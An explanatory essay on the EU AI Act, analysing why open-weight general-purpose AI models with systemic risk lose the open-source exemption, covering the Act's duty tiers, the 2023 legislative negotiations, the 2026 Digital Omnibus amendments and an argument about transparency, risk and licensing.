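# Why open-weight AI models with systemic risk are not exempt from the EU's systemic-risk duties

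## The two tiers of EU duties and the exemption for open models

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, which EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) lists by date and article. Much of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks that companies build into many different products.

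Chapter V has two tiers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must meet a basic set, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most powerful models, must also meet a second set about testing, risk and security. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic duties, but only while the model is not classed as having systemic risk. Once it is, the provider has the same duties whether it lets anyone download the model or keeps it on its own servers.

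### Models, providers and compute

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model is a component, which becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a downloadable file of model parameters is a model, and a start-up creates a system when it builds a chat application on it. Article 2(12) of the Act contains a separate open-source exemption for systems, which does not affect the duties of model providers.

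The European Commission's page for *Article 3* gives the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers models offered as downloads as well as those offered through paid online services. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

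That definition contains no number, and a developer cannot easily check "significant generality" against a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as the working test, measured as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on the kind of number computers use to represent fractions. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both model size and the amount of data. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly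 10^23 FLOP.

The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is narrow. An unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can still qualify. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Its guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

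The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also place a model there by decision. Both routes are based on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

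All these duties fall on the provider, which is the person or body, including a public authority, that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission counts downloads as a way of doing this, alongside cloud services and APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. Offering a model for free therefore does not take it outside the Act. Chapter V covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, even if its head office is in California or Hangzhou.

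Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. In the European Commission's reading, they become providers themselves only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Under its reading, even these new providers have to document only their changes and the new training data. Most people who adapt a published model therefore have no duties under Chapter V, and the duties stay with whoever released the original.

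### What "open" means

The most important parameters here are the weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells or offers access to the model.

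Article 53(2), as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, limits the Act's exemption to models that meet two conditions. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The conditions do not require publishing the training data or training code, so a release can qualify as free and open-source under the Act even if the public has no way to inspect what went into the model.

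Many open-weight releases could fail the licence condition. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a law firm's guide to the Commission's guidelines, lists disqualifying terms such as a restriction to non-commercial or research use, or a requirement to get a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of users. A licence can still require credit to the original developer or distribution under comparable conditions. Under the European Commission's *Recital 103* (recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), a provider who charges for a model or monetises it in another way, such as through paid technical support, should not benefit from the exemption. Hosting the model on an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

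These conditions matter only for models below the systemic-risk tier. There, a company that publishes weights under a research-only licence has the same duties as a closed provider, while a competitor with a permissive licence has fewer. In the systemic-risk tier, both companies have the full set of duties, whatever their licence.

### The basic duties

Article 53(1) gives providers four duties. The first is to keep technical documentation of the model and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers. National authorities can also obtain it. According to the Commission, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption.

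The model's provider must give a second set of documents to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, without waiting for a request. These documents cover the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. Downstream providers need to know what the model can and cannot do, partly because they have their own duties under the Act.

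The other two duties concern the model's training data. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The European Commission's *Recital 106* extends this duty to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. The provider must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

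Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union, by written mandate, before they place a model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative carries out the provider's obligations and procedures on its behalf, so the AI Office has someone in the EU to deal with.

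The open-source exemption removes three of these five duties: the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. The exemption is thus fairly consistent in sparing providers from documenting for the authorities what they have already made public. The same recital excludes models with systemic risk from the exemption, on the ground that openness alone is not a sufficient reason to excuse their providers.

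### The systemic-risk duties

Article 55 applies "in addition to" Articles 53 and 54 (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model produce harmful results.

The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. This is the widest of the four duties because it covers risks from the model's development, release and use. For an open-weight model, use includes whatever people do with copies the provider never sees.

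The provider must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

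The fourth duty is to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission says this is meant to prevent theft, misuse or widespread consequences of malfunction.

The table sets out who owes what. "Open" here means a release that meets the conditions of Article 53(2).

| Duty | Closed model with systemic risk | Open model below the systemic-risk tier | Open model with systemic risk |
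|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Art. 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers, Art. 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training-content summary, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, Art. 54 (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, Art. 55(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, Art. 55(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
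| Serious-incident reporting, Art. 55(1)(c) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, Art. 55(1)(d) | Yes | No | Yes |

A free licence does not exempt the provider of a systemic-risk model from any of the obligations, as Osborne (2025) tells developers in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for the Linux Foundation's European arm.

Open models gain more duties than closed ones when they enter the upper tier. For a model from outside the EU, the number rises from two to nine if it is open and from five to nine if it is closed. Three of the open model's seven new duties apply because it loses the exemption. The other four would apply even if the exemption extended to models with systemic risk, because Articles 53(2) and 54(6) only exempt open models from documentation and from appointing a representative. Article 55, which sets the systemic-risk duties, has no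 exemption for open models.

Providers can show that they meet all these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. A provider that does not follow the code must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### Dates and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not enforce them, and the AI Office promised to treat providers that had signed the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately.

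That year ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogue", the talks that the AI Office has held with providers since 2025, and to use its formal powers if those talks fall short. Since the end of July 2026, a case can also start with a complaint from a company that builds on a provider's model, lodged through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

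Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider of an open-weight model released in late July 2025 can therefore wait until that deadline, while the provider of a model of the same size released two weeks later owed the duties from the day of release.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act shortly before enforcement began but left the exemption unchanged. Article 53(2) in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still describes an exempt release in the words that Slaughter and May quoted from the original Act, and it still excludes models with systemic risk.

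The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines for model providers to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies above €500 million in turnover, so a company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined up to €3 billion. The maximum for any provider below that threshold is €15 million, even for a small laboratory that earns nothing from the model it gave away. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must hear the provider first and keep the fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

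## How the exclusion was written into law

The rule that denies the open-source exemption to models with systemic risk was originally much broader. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to deny an open-source exemption to every foundation model, roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. In December 2023 negotiators narrowed that exclusion to the most powerful models. The final text is therefore more favorable to open developers than Parliament's draft, but less favorable than the Commission's original proposal, which had no rules for models.

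### From no model rules to rules for every model

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. It regulated AI systems according to their use, with the heaviest duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. A developer who only published a model had no duties. In *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub and others later welcomed the clarity of this approach, because it covered an open model only once someone built it into a high-risk system.

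The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added a category of "general purpose AI systems" in its negotiating position of late 2022, before Parliament voted. The category could include open-source software, and it applied even when the provider supplied only a pre-trained model. Open-source projects would have had to meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems.

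Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A new Article 28b set duties for providers of foundation models, which Parliament defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), written by lawyers for Inside Privacy, called this perhaps the most significant change from the Commission and Council drafts.

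Article 28b, an amendment reproduced in Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation*, required providers to comply before release even if their models were "provided under free and open source licences". Article 2(5e) exempted most open-source AI components from the Act, but not foundation models.

The duties were heavy, and they did not vary with the size of the model. Every provider had to:

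- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- control the quality of its training data;
- test the model for safety and cybersecurity throughout development;
- write technical documentation and keep it available for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data, an early form of the training-content summary that all providers must publish today.

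Parliament justified these duties in its Recital 60g by noting that companies building on a foundation model have little control over how someone else develops it. An open licence only partly addresses that concern, because a company that downloads the weights can test and retrain the model but had no say in its original training.

Parliament's Recital 12b might have exempted some open-source developers. The duties applied to models that a provider made available on the market or put into service, and the recital stated that uploading open-source components to a public repository was neither. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* called the combination ambiguous. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so a cautious developer could not have relied on this one. It would have been of little use to companies anyway, because it treated paid technical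 support, or a platform that earns money from other services, as possible signs of commercial activity. Article 28b therefore clearly covered commercial open releases, but it was unclear whether it covered releases by volunteers.

### What open-source developers asked for

On the day of the vote, Creative Commons argued in *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023) that developers should not fall under the Act merely for making open-source software available in public repositories. It then joined EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future in the joint paper, which addressed the trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

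The six organisations had practical objections to Article 28b. A quality management system requires a finished product and staff who know the law, and a volunteer project usually has neither. Developers who borrow time on someone else's computers cannot measure the energy they use. It was also unclear who would keep documents for ten years in a project with no formal organisation. EleutherAI was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

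Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub and others proposed splitting the duties into two tiers. A baseline of risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency would apply to all foundation models on the market or in service. More demanding duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or crossed a threshold, which the AI Office would set and periodically review. The groups did not ask for models above the threshold to be exempt because they were open. They also accepted that openness and transparency do not by themselves ensure good outcomes, and Recital 104 now gives a similar reason for the exclusion.

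However, they also asked lawmakers to clarify that developing open components together and sharing them in public repositories did not bring developers under the Act. This could have fully exempted models of any size that were published without any commercial activity.

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, wanted to tie the duties to a model's intended use instead. Its paper *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* proposed amendments under which Article 28b would cover only models intended for high-risk systems, and makers of high-risk systems could use only models that complied with it. A developer who put an open model on the market for research or low-risk uses would have had to make "best efforts" towards general principles such as safety and fairness. Stability AI argued that independent researchers could not meet the same procedural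 demands as a corporation, and that those who had only fine-tuned someone else's model might not have the original training data.

The joint paper left room for a threshold that would cover a very powerful model released for research, if the model was on the market or in service. Stability AI's amendments would have subjected the same model only to best-efforts principles, however capable it was, as long as nobody intended it for a high-risk system.

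The table compares the main requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Request | Made by | Outcome in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties only above a reviewable threshold | Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub and others | Largely met. The compute presumption is in Article 51(2), and the Commission can amend it. |
| Distinct treatment of open development | Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub and others | Met only below the systemic-risk tier. |
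| No duties for sharing models in public repositories | Both | Partly met. The Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, but a free download can count. |
| Research exemption that allows limited real-world testing | Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub and others | Refused. Article 2(8) still leaves real-world testing outside the exemption. |
| Research exemption that covers models as well as systems | Stability AI | Met in Article 2(8). |
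| Model duties only for high-risk uses | Stability AI | Refused. The tiers depend on capabilities and impact. |
| "Best practices" in place of the "state of the art" | Stability AI | Refused for model evaluation under Article 55. |

Below the systemic-risk tier, the Act gave open developers lighter obligations than the six organisations had asked for. Their paper would have required every foundation model on the market to undergo a risk assessment and come with technical documentation. The Act requires neither from providers of open models in this lower tier. Articles 53 and 55 also do not require a quality management system, which had worried the organisations most. In the upper tier, the organisations got the threshold but no separate treatment for open releases.

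### The challenge from France, Germany and Italy

By November 2023, Italy, France and Germany were questioning whether the Act should impose duties on models at all. They set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper dated 18 November. A non-paper is an informal document that governments circulate for discussion. The three governments supported comprehensive regulation of AI systems and wanted a framework that "fosters innovation and competition".

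Germany, France and Italy mainly argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself, because risk comes from how people apply it. Digital Watch reprinted their paper in *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. For foundation models, the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", as Rinke reported for Reuters in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*.

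Under the French, German and Italian plan, developers would have published technical sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. A European body would have drawn up guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reported that the plan would initially carry no sanctions.

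Under this approach, the question of an open-source exemption would not have arisen, because the Act would have contained no binding duties for models. The approach had an obvious weakness for open-weight models, because rules for applications reach companies that put products on the market, and someone who downloads a model and misuses it privately does not do that.

The non-paper is good evidence of what the three governments wanted, but what happened inside the negotiations is known mainly from the press. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that negotiators had agreed on a tiered approach, with stricter controls for the most powerful models, and that the three governments were retreating from it. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) described Parliament officials walking out after the three governments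 took their case to Spain, which chaired the Council at the time. The Reuters report in Euronews' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation* (2023) was more optimistic and said the agreement was expected to speed up the talks.

These accounts disagree about the mood, and the trilogue was closed, so the walkout is best treated as an unconfirmed press report. ITPro's account of an earlier deal on tiers is easier to believe, because the joint paper shows that a public proposal for a threshold already existed. If ITPro is right, the December agreement returned to a structure that negotiators had already accepted.

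### The December 2023 agreement

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. The agreement kept binding duties for models, against the wishes of the three governments, but divided the duties into two tiers. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP were presumed to fall in the upper tier, and the open-source exemption applied only to the lower tier. Parliament approved the full text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act was signed on 13 June 2024.

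The table below follows the treatment of open models from draft to draft.

| Text | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No duties for models as such |
| Council position, late 2022 | General-purpose AI in scope, including as open-source software |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | All foundation models bound, with no open-source exemption |
| Non-paper, November 2023 | Codes of conduct in place of binding model duties |
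| Final Act, June 2024 | Exempt from some duties unless the model has systemic risk |

Parliament kept enforceable duties. The Code of Practice partly reflects the three governments' preference for codes, but it does not replace the legal duties.

Parliament's Recital 12b also survived, but with a different function. In June 2023, its list of signs of commercial activity, such as paid support, was used to help determine whether an open component was on the market. A similar list in the final Recital 103 is used to determine whether a provider can claim the exemption.

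The drafts record positions and outcomes, but not who proposed the 10^25 threshold or who insisted on keeping open models in the upper tier. Parliament may have made the exclusion a condition of granting open models any exemption. The sequence of drafts is consistent with this, since Parliament at first refused an exemption, but it doesn't prove it.

### What the 2026 amending law left alone

Lawmakers amended the Act two years later with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its final position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, as MLex reported in *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force* (2026).

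The European Parliament and Council made 43 numbered sets of changes to the AI Act, and none of them amends Articles 51 to 55. The definition of the upper tier, the compute presumption, the open-source exemption and the systemic-risk duties are unchanged since 2024, as are the designation criteria in Annex XIII and the rules on fines in Article 101. The amending law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but gave model providers no extra time.

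Several changes to nearby provisions still affect providers of open-weight models with systemic risk. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets uniform rules for applying an EU law. It now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. Providers can still rely on a code that passes, but according to Recital 41 of the new law, following one does not create a legal presumption of conformity.

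The revised Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including AI models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if the model is free and open. A new entry in Article 99(4) makes breaches subject to fines. The developer of an open model below the systemic-risk tier could therefore have to give information to some downstream companies, despite being exempt from Article 53(1)(b). The article does not specify how a written agreement would work when a company simply downloads the weights.

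Lawmakers took account of open release in another part of the same law. That part bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, including some systems that lack adequate safeguards against such use. Under Recital 12, if users get around the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, considering "its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The European Parliament and Council added no similar qualification to Article 55.

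## The argument for the exclusion, premise by premise

Article 53(2) withdraws the open-source exemption from models with systemic risk but gives no reason. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 come closest to an official explanation. The Commission says the exemption exists because open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and because a provider who publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already made the model highly transparent. For a model with systemic risk, however, it states that a free and open-source licence "is not sufficient to exempt its provider".

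The Commission does not explain why openness is insufficient. The structure of the Act suggests an argument with four premises:

1. The exemption lifts transparency duties because publication already supplies much of that transparency.
2. The systemic-risk duties serve another end, which is to find and reduce large-scale harm.
3. Publishing the weights, architecture and usage information does not do that work.
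4. The risk comes from a model's capability and reach, which a licence does not reduce.

It follows that openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse a provider.

An open developer could dispute this conclusion by claiming that publication already fulfils the purpose of the duties, or that an open model is safe enough not to need them. The text of the law and the Code of Practice largely settle the first claim. Whether open models are safer is an empirical dispute, so it matters how much of the argument depends on it.

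The four premises leave out research and innovation. A powerful open model presumably helps researchers at least as much as a weak one, so this reason for leniency also applies in the upper tier. But even in the lower tier, it does not seem to have been enough to lift a duty. The Act still requires open developers to write a copyright policy and a training summary, though both take time, because publishing a model does not replace either. Lawmakers wanted to reduce open developers' duties to help innovation, but they chose which duties to lift on the basis of transparency.

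The duty to appoint an EU representative fits this pattern less well, since publishing a model's weights does not provide a contact person. The exemption probably covers this duty because an exempt provider has few obligations left for a representative to carry out.

### How much transparency an open release supplies

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what providers must tell the companies that build on their models. An exempt release already includes most of this information. Under the guidelines, the usage information a provider publishes must at least describe the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it into a product.

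| Information required by Annex XII | What an exempt release makes public |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Both |
| Licence and acceptable use policies | The licence, which sets the terms of use |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Usually apparent from the release itself |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | The types; users can usually find out the rest by running the model |
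| Tools, infrastructure and instructions for integration | Yes, in the usage information |
| Intended tasks and suitable kinds of AI system | Partly, through the description of capabilities and limitations |
| Type, origin and curation of training, testing and validation data | No, apart from what the training summary covers |

A downstream company therefore loses little when the provider of an open model is exempt. It can also test the weights itself, while a customer of a closed provider depends more on what the provider chooses to disclose.

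The exemption deprives the authorities of more information than it does downstream companies. The documentation for authorities must include the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", according to the European Commission's text of Article 53. Nobody can read these from the model's weights, and a model can meet every condition of the exemption even if its developer has never disclosed whether or how it tested the model. The first premise is therefore close to true for downstream companies but only half true for the AI Office.

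### Whom the systemic-risk duties protect

Documentation mainly helps people who deal with the model: companies that build on it and officials who supervise it. The systemic-risk duties also protect people who have no dealings with it at all. The Code of Practice, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
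- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A company can switch models if the documentation is poor, but residents can't choose which model someone uses to help attack their city's power grid. Better documentation for the model's customers would not protect those residents.

The second premise is right about the main purpose of each set of duties, but documentation also has some bearing on safety. The two sets overlap because the technical documentation required by Article 53 includes evaluation results, and Article 55 also requires evaluation.

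### What a downloader gets in place of each duty

Article 55 states the systemic-risk duties in a few lines, and the Safety and Security chapter of the Code explains in detail how a provider can meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The European Commission says the Code does not create new duties or extend existing ones, but it is still the best available guide to the work that publishing a model would have to replace.

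**Evaluation.** Anyone who downloads the weights can inspect the model's internal activations (the values it computes while processing an input), retrain it, and run as many tests as their hardware allows. Closed providers rarely give outsiders this much access. The Code accepts publishing the weights as one way to give independent evaluators access after release.

However, access to a model does not guarantee that anyone will evaluate it properly. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the Code, evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They need expertise in the specific risk, enough computing power and enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. The provider must normally use independent evaluators as well as its own staff. Nobody who downloads a model has to do any of this or tell the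 AI Office what they find.

An open release also gives evaluators incomplete access. The Code gives them access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as one that never refuses a request, if the provider has made one. A provider that publishes only its safety-trained version has not supplied this less restricted version. Evaluators may also need training data and earlier test results, and an open release does not have to include either.

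Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market, but outside researchers who rely on the public weights can start only on the day of release, when everyone else can download them too.

**Risk assessment and mitigation.** Signatories must identify the risks, work out how each could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. They compare the results with limits they set and justified in a written framework. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not release the model until they have reduced it. Publishing the model cannot replace this process, because the process is supposed to inform decisions such as whether to publish.

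Downloaders can add safeguards to their own copies. For example, a company that makes a tutoring app could train the model to refuse questions about explosives and could filter its answers. This protects users of the app but has no effect on anyone else's copy. Another downloader could remove the original developer's safeguards. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, acknowledges that people can circumvent or remove mitigations more easily when a model is open.

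Publication also limits which mitigations a provider can use. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can still work, because it shapes the weights that people download. Monitoring users' prompts and the model's answers works only on computers where someone has chosen to install it. Publication doesn't replace any of the work this duty requires of the provider, and it makes some of that work harder.

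The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider of an open-weight model may never learn this, since it has no record of what people do with their copies.

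Under the Future of Life Institute's text, signatories report to the best of their knowledge and note what they could not establish. They must look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, and tell users and downstream companies how to report them. A provider can do all of this for an open model, although its reports will probably contain less than those from the provider of a closed model with usage logs.

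If investigators recover an attacker's prompts after an incident, they can use the public weights to run the same model and study its answers. But the weights contain no record of what happened on other people's computers, so downloading them is no substitute for the reports.

The cybersecurity duty is the exception to the third premise, because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. The Code's security commitment ends for a model when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also does not apply to a model, even a closed one, that is less capable than at least one downloadable model.

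Publishing a model removes the reason for most of the cybersecurity protection, but only from the day of release. Until then, a thief could release the model before the provider has finished testing it or adding safeguards. A provider that publishes a safety-trained version may also keep an unrestricted version that still needs protection. Article 55, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, sets no end date for the cybersecurity duty and also covers the model's physical infrastructure. The limit in the Code is therefore an interpretation of "adequate" protection, not an exemption in the Act.

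The third premise therefore holds for evaluation, mitigation and incident reporting. For cybersecurity, it holds only until release.

### Capability, reach and the licence

A licence determines what people may lawfully do with a model without changing the model's capabilities. The same weights can produce the same malicious code whether their licence permits any use or only research.

The European Commission similarly does not let safeguards take a model out of the upper tier. A provider can try to show that its model is not among the most capable, but it cannot argue for removal on the grounds that safeguards keep the risk under control. Safeguards count towards the duty to mitigate risk instead. If measures designed to reduce risk do not take a model out of the tier, it is hard to see why an open licence should.

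Under the guidelines, a free and open-source licence can restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A provider can also verify users' identities before they download the model. Licence restrictions may influence a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit, but they will do little to stop someone who is planning a chemical attack and already risks a long prison sentence.

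A free licence is more likely to increase a model's reach than to reduce it, because people can use the model without paying or getting special permission. The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes release and distribution strategies and how easily attackers can remove a model's guardrails.

But risk also depends on how well people can defend themselves, and the Code includes the balance between offence and defence in the same list. If public weights helped security researchers fix software flaws faster than criminals could exploit them, open release could reduce the total harm without making the model less capable or less widely used. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question. A licence does not reduce capability or reach, as the fourth premise states, but this does not prove that openness leaves the overall risk unchanged.

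### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who defend the exclusion could be making a weak claim, that openness does not excuse a provider from the duties, or a strong claim, that openness does not reduce risk. Someone can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model has a 2% chance of contributing to a disaster over its lifetime, and that releasing it openly would help defenders enough to lower the chance to 1%. The strong claim would then be false, but a 1% chance of disaster would still be a good reason to test the model and look for ways to reduce the risk further. Without assessing the model, nobody could know that openness had lowered its risk to 1% rather than raised it to 4%.

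The weak claim is enough to justify the law. Evidence that openness reduces risk on average would not show that every open model in the upper tier is safe enough to leave unexamined. A full exemption would be justified only if openness reduced risk so much and so reliably that assessing individual models was no longer worthwhile. That is a much stronger claim than the usual case for open models. In their 2023 joint paper, Creative Commons and other groups accepted heavier duties for open models above a threshold, so they did not make this claim.

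The Commission also makes only the weak claim. It says openness is "not sufficient", which allows that openness may help, and it acknowledges in its questions and answers that open release of advanced models may bring "significant societal benefits", including for AI safety research.

Evidence that openness reduces risk could still affect what a provider has to do. Under the Code, signatories' assessment and mitigation efforts should be proportionate to the risk. A provider that can show open release strengthens defences could argue that it needs fewer additional mitigations. It would make that argument in its risk assessment, so the argument could not excuse it from doing one.

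Chapter V does not ban publishing the weights of the most capable models or impose extra duties that apply only to open releases. Lawmakers would need something like the strong claim to justify harsher rules like these.

### The case for partial relief

Even if openness does not justify a full exemption from the systemic-risk duties, it might justify lighter versions of some of them. Lawmakers could have written a separate set of duties for open models in Article 55, and the four premises do not show that they were right not to.

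This objection shows that the argument does not prove open and closed providers must have identical duties. It has less force against the rules in practice, because the Code already gives open providers partial relief. The security commitment ends once the weights are published, and public weights can count as access for independent evaluators. Both concessions follow the reasoning of the original exemption, that a provider has less to do where publication achieves a duty's purpose or makes the duty pointless.

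The Code's concessions are less secure than an exemption in the Act would be. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the concessions could change. Providers that have not signed the Code also cannot be sure the Commission will accept the same limits from them.

Adapting the duties to open release can also make them harder to meet. The Code requires safety mitigations that can withstand attempts to defeat them, including by retraining the model, and providers must take their release strategy into account. A safeguard that is good enough for a model on a company's own servers may therefore be too weak for one whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

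### The return of the documentation duties

The hardest part of the rule to defend is that open models lose their exemption from documentation duties when they are classified as having systemic risk. Their weights are just as public as before. If publishing the weights provided enough transparency below the threshold, it is not obvious why it should provide less above it.

The four premises do not answer this objection, because they mainly explain why open providers have to evaluate models and mitigate risks. The exemption in Article 53(2) covers documentation, not those duties. The Commission's statement that a free licence is "not sufficient" also refers to the transparency duties. Justifying the exclusion therefore requires a further premise, that documentation serves an additional purpose when a model may cause large-scale harm.

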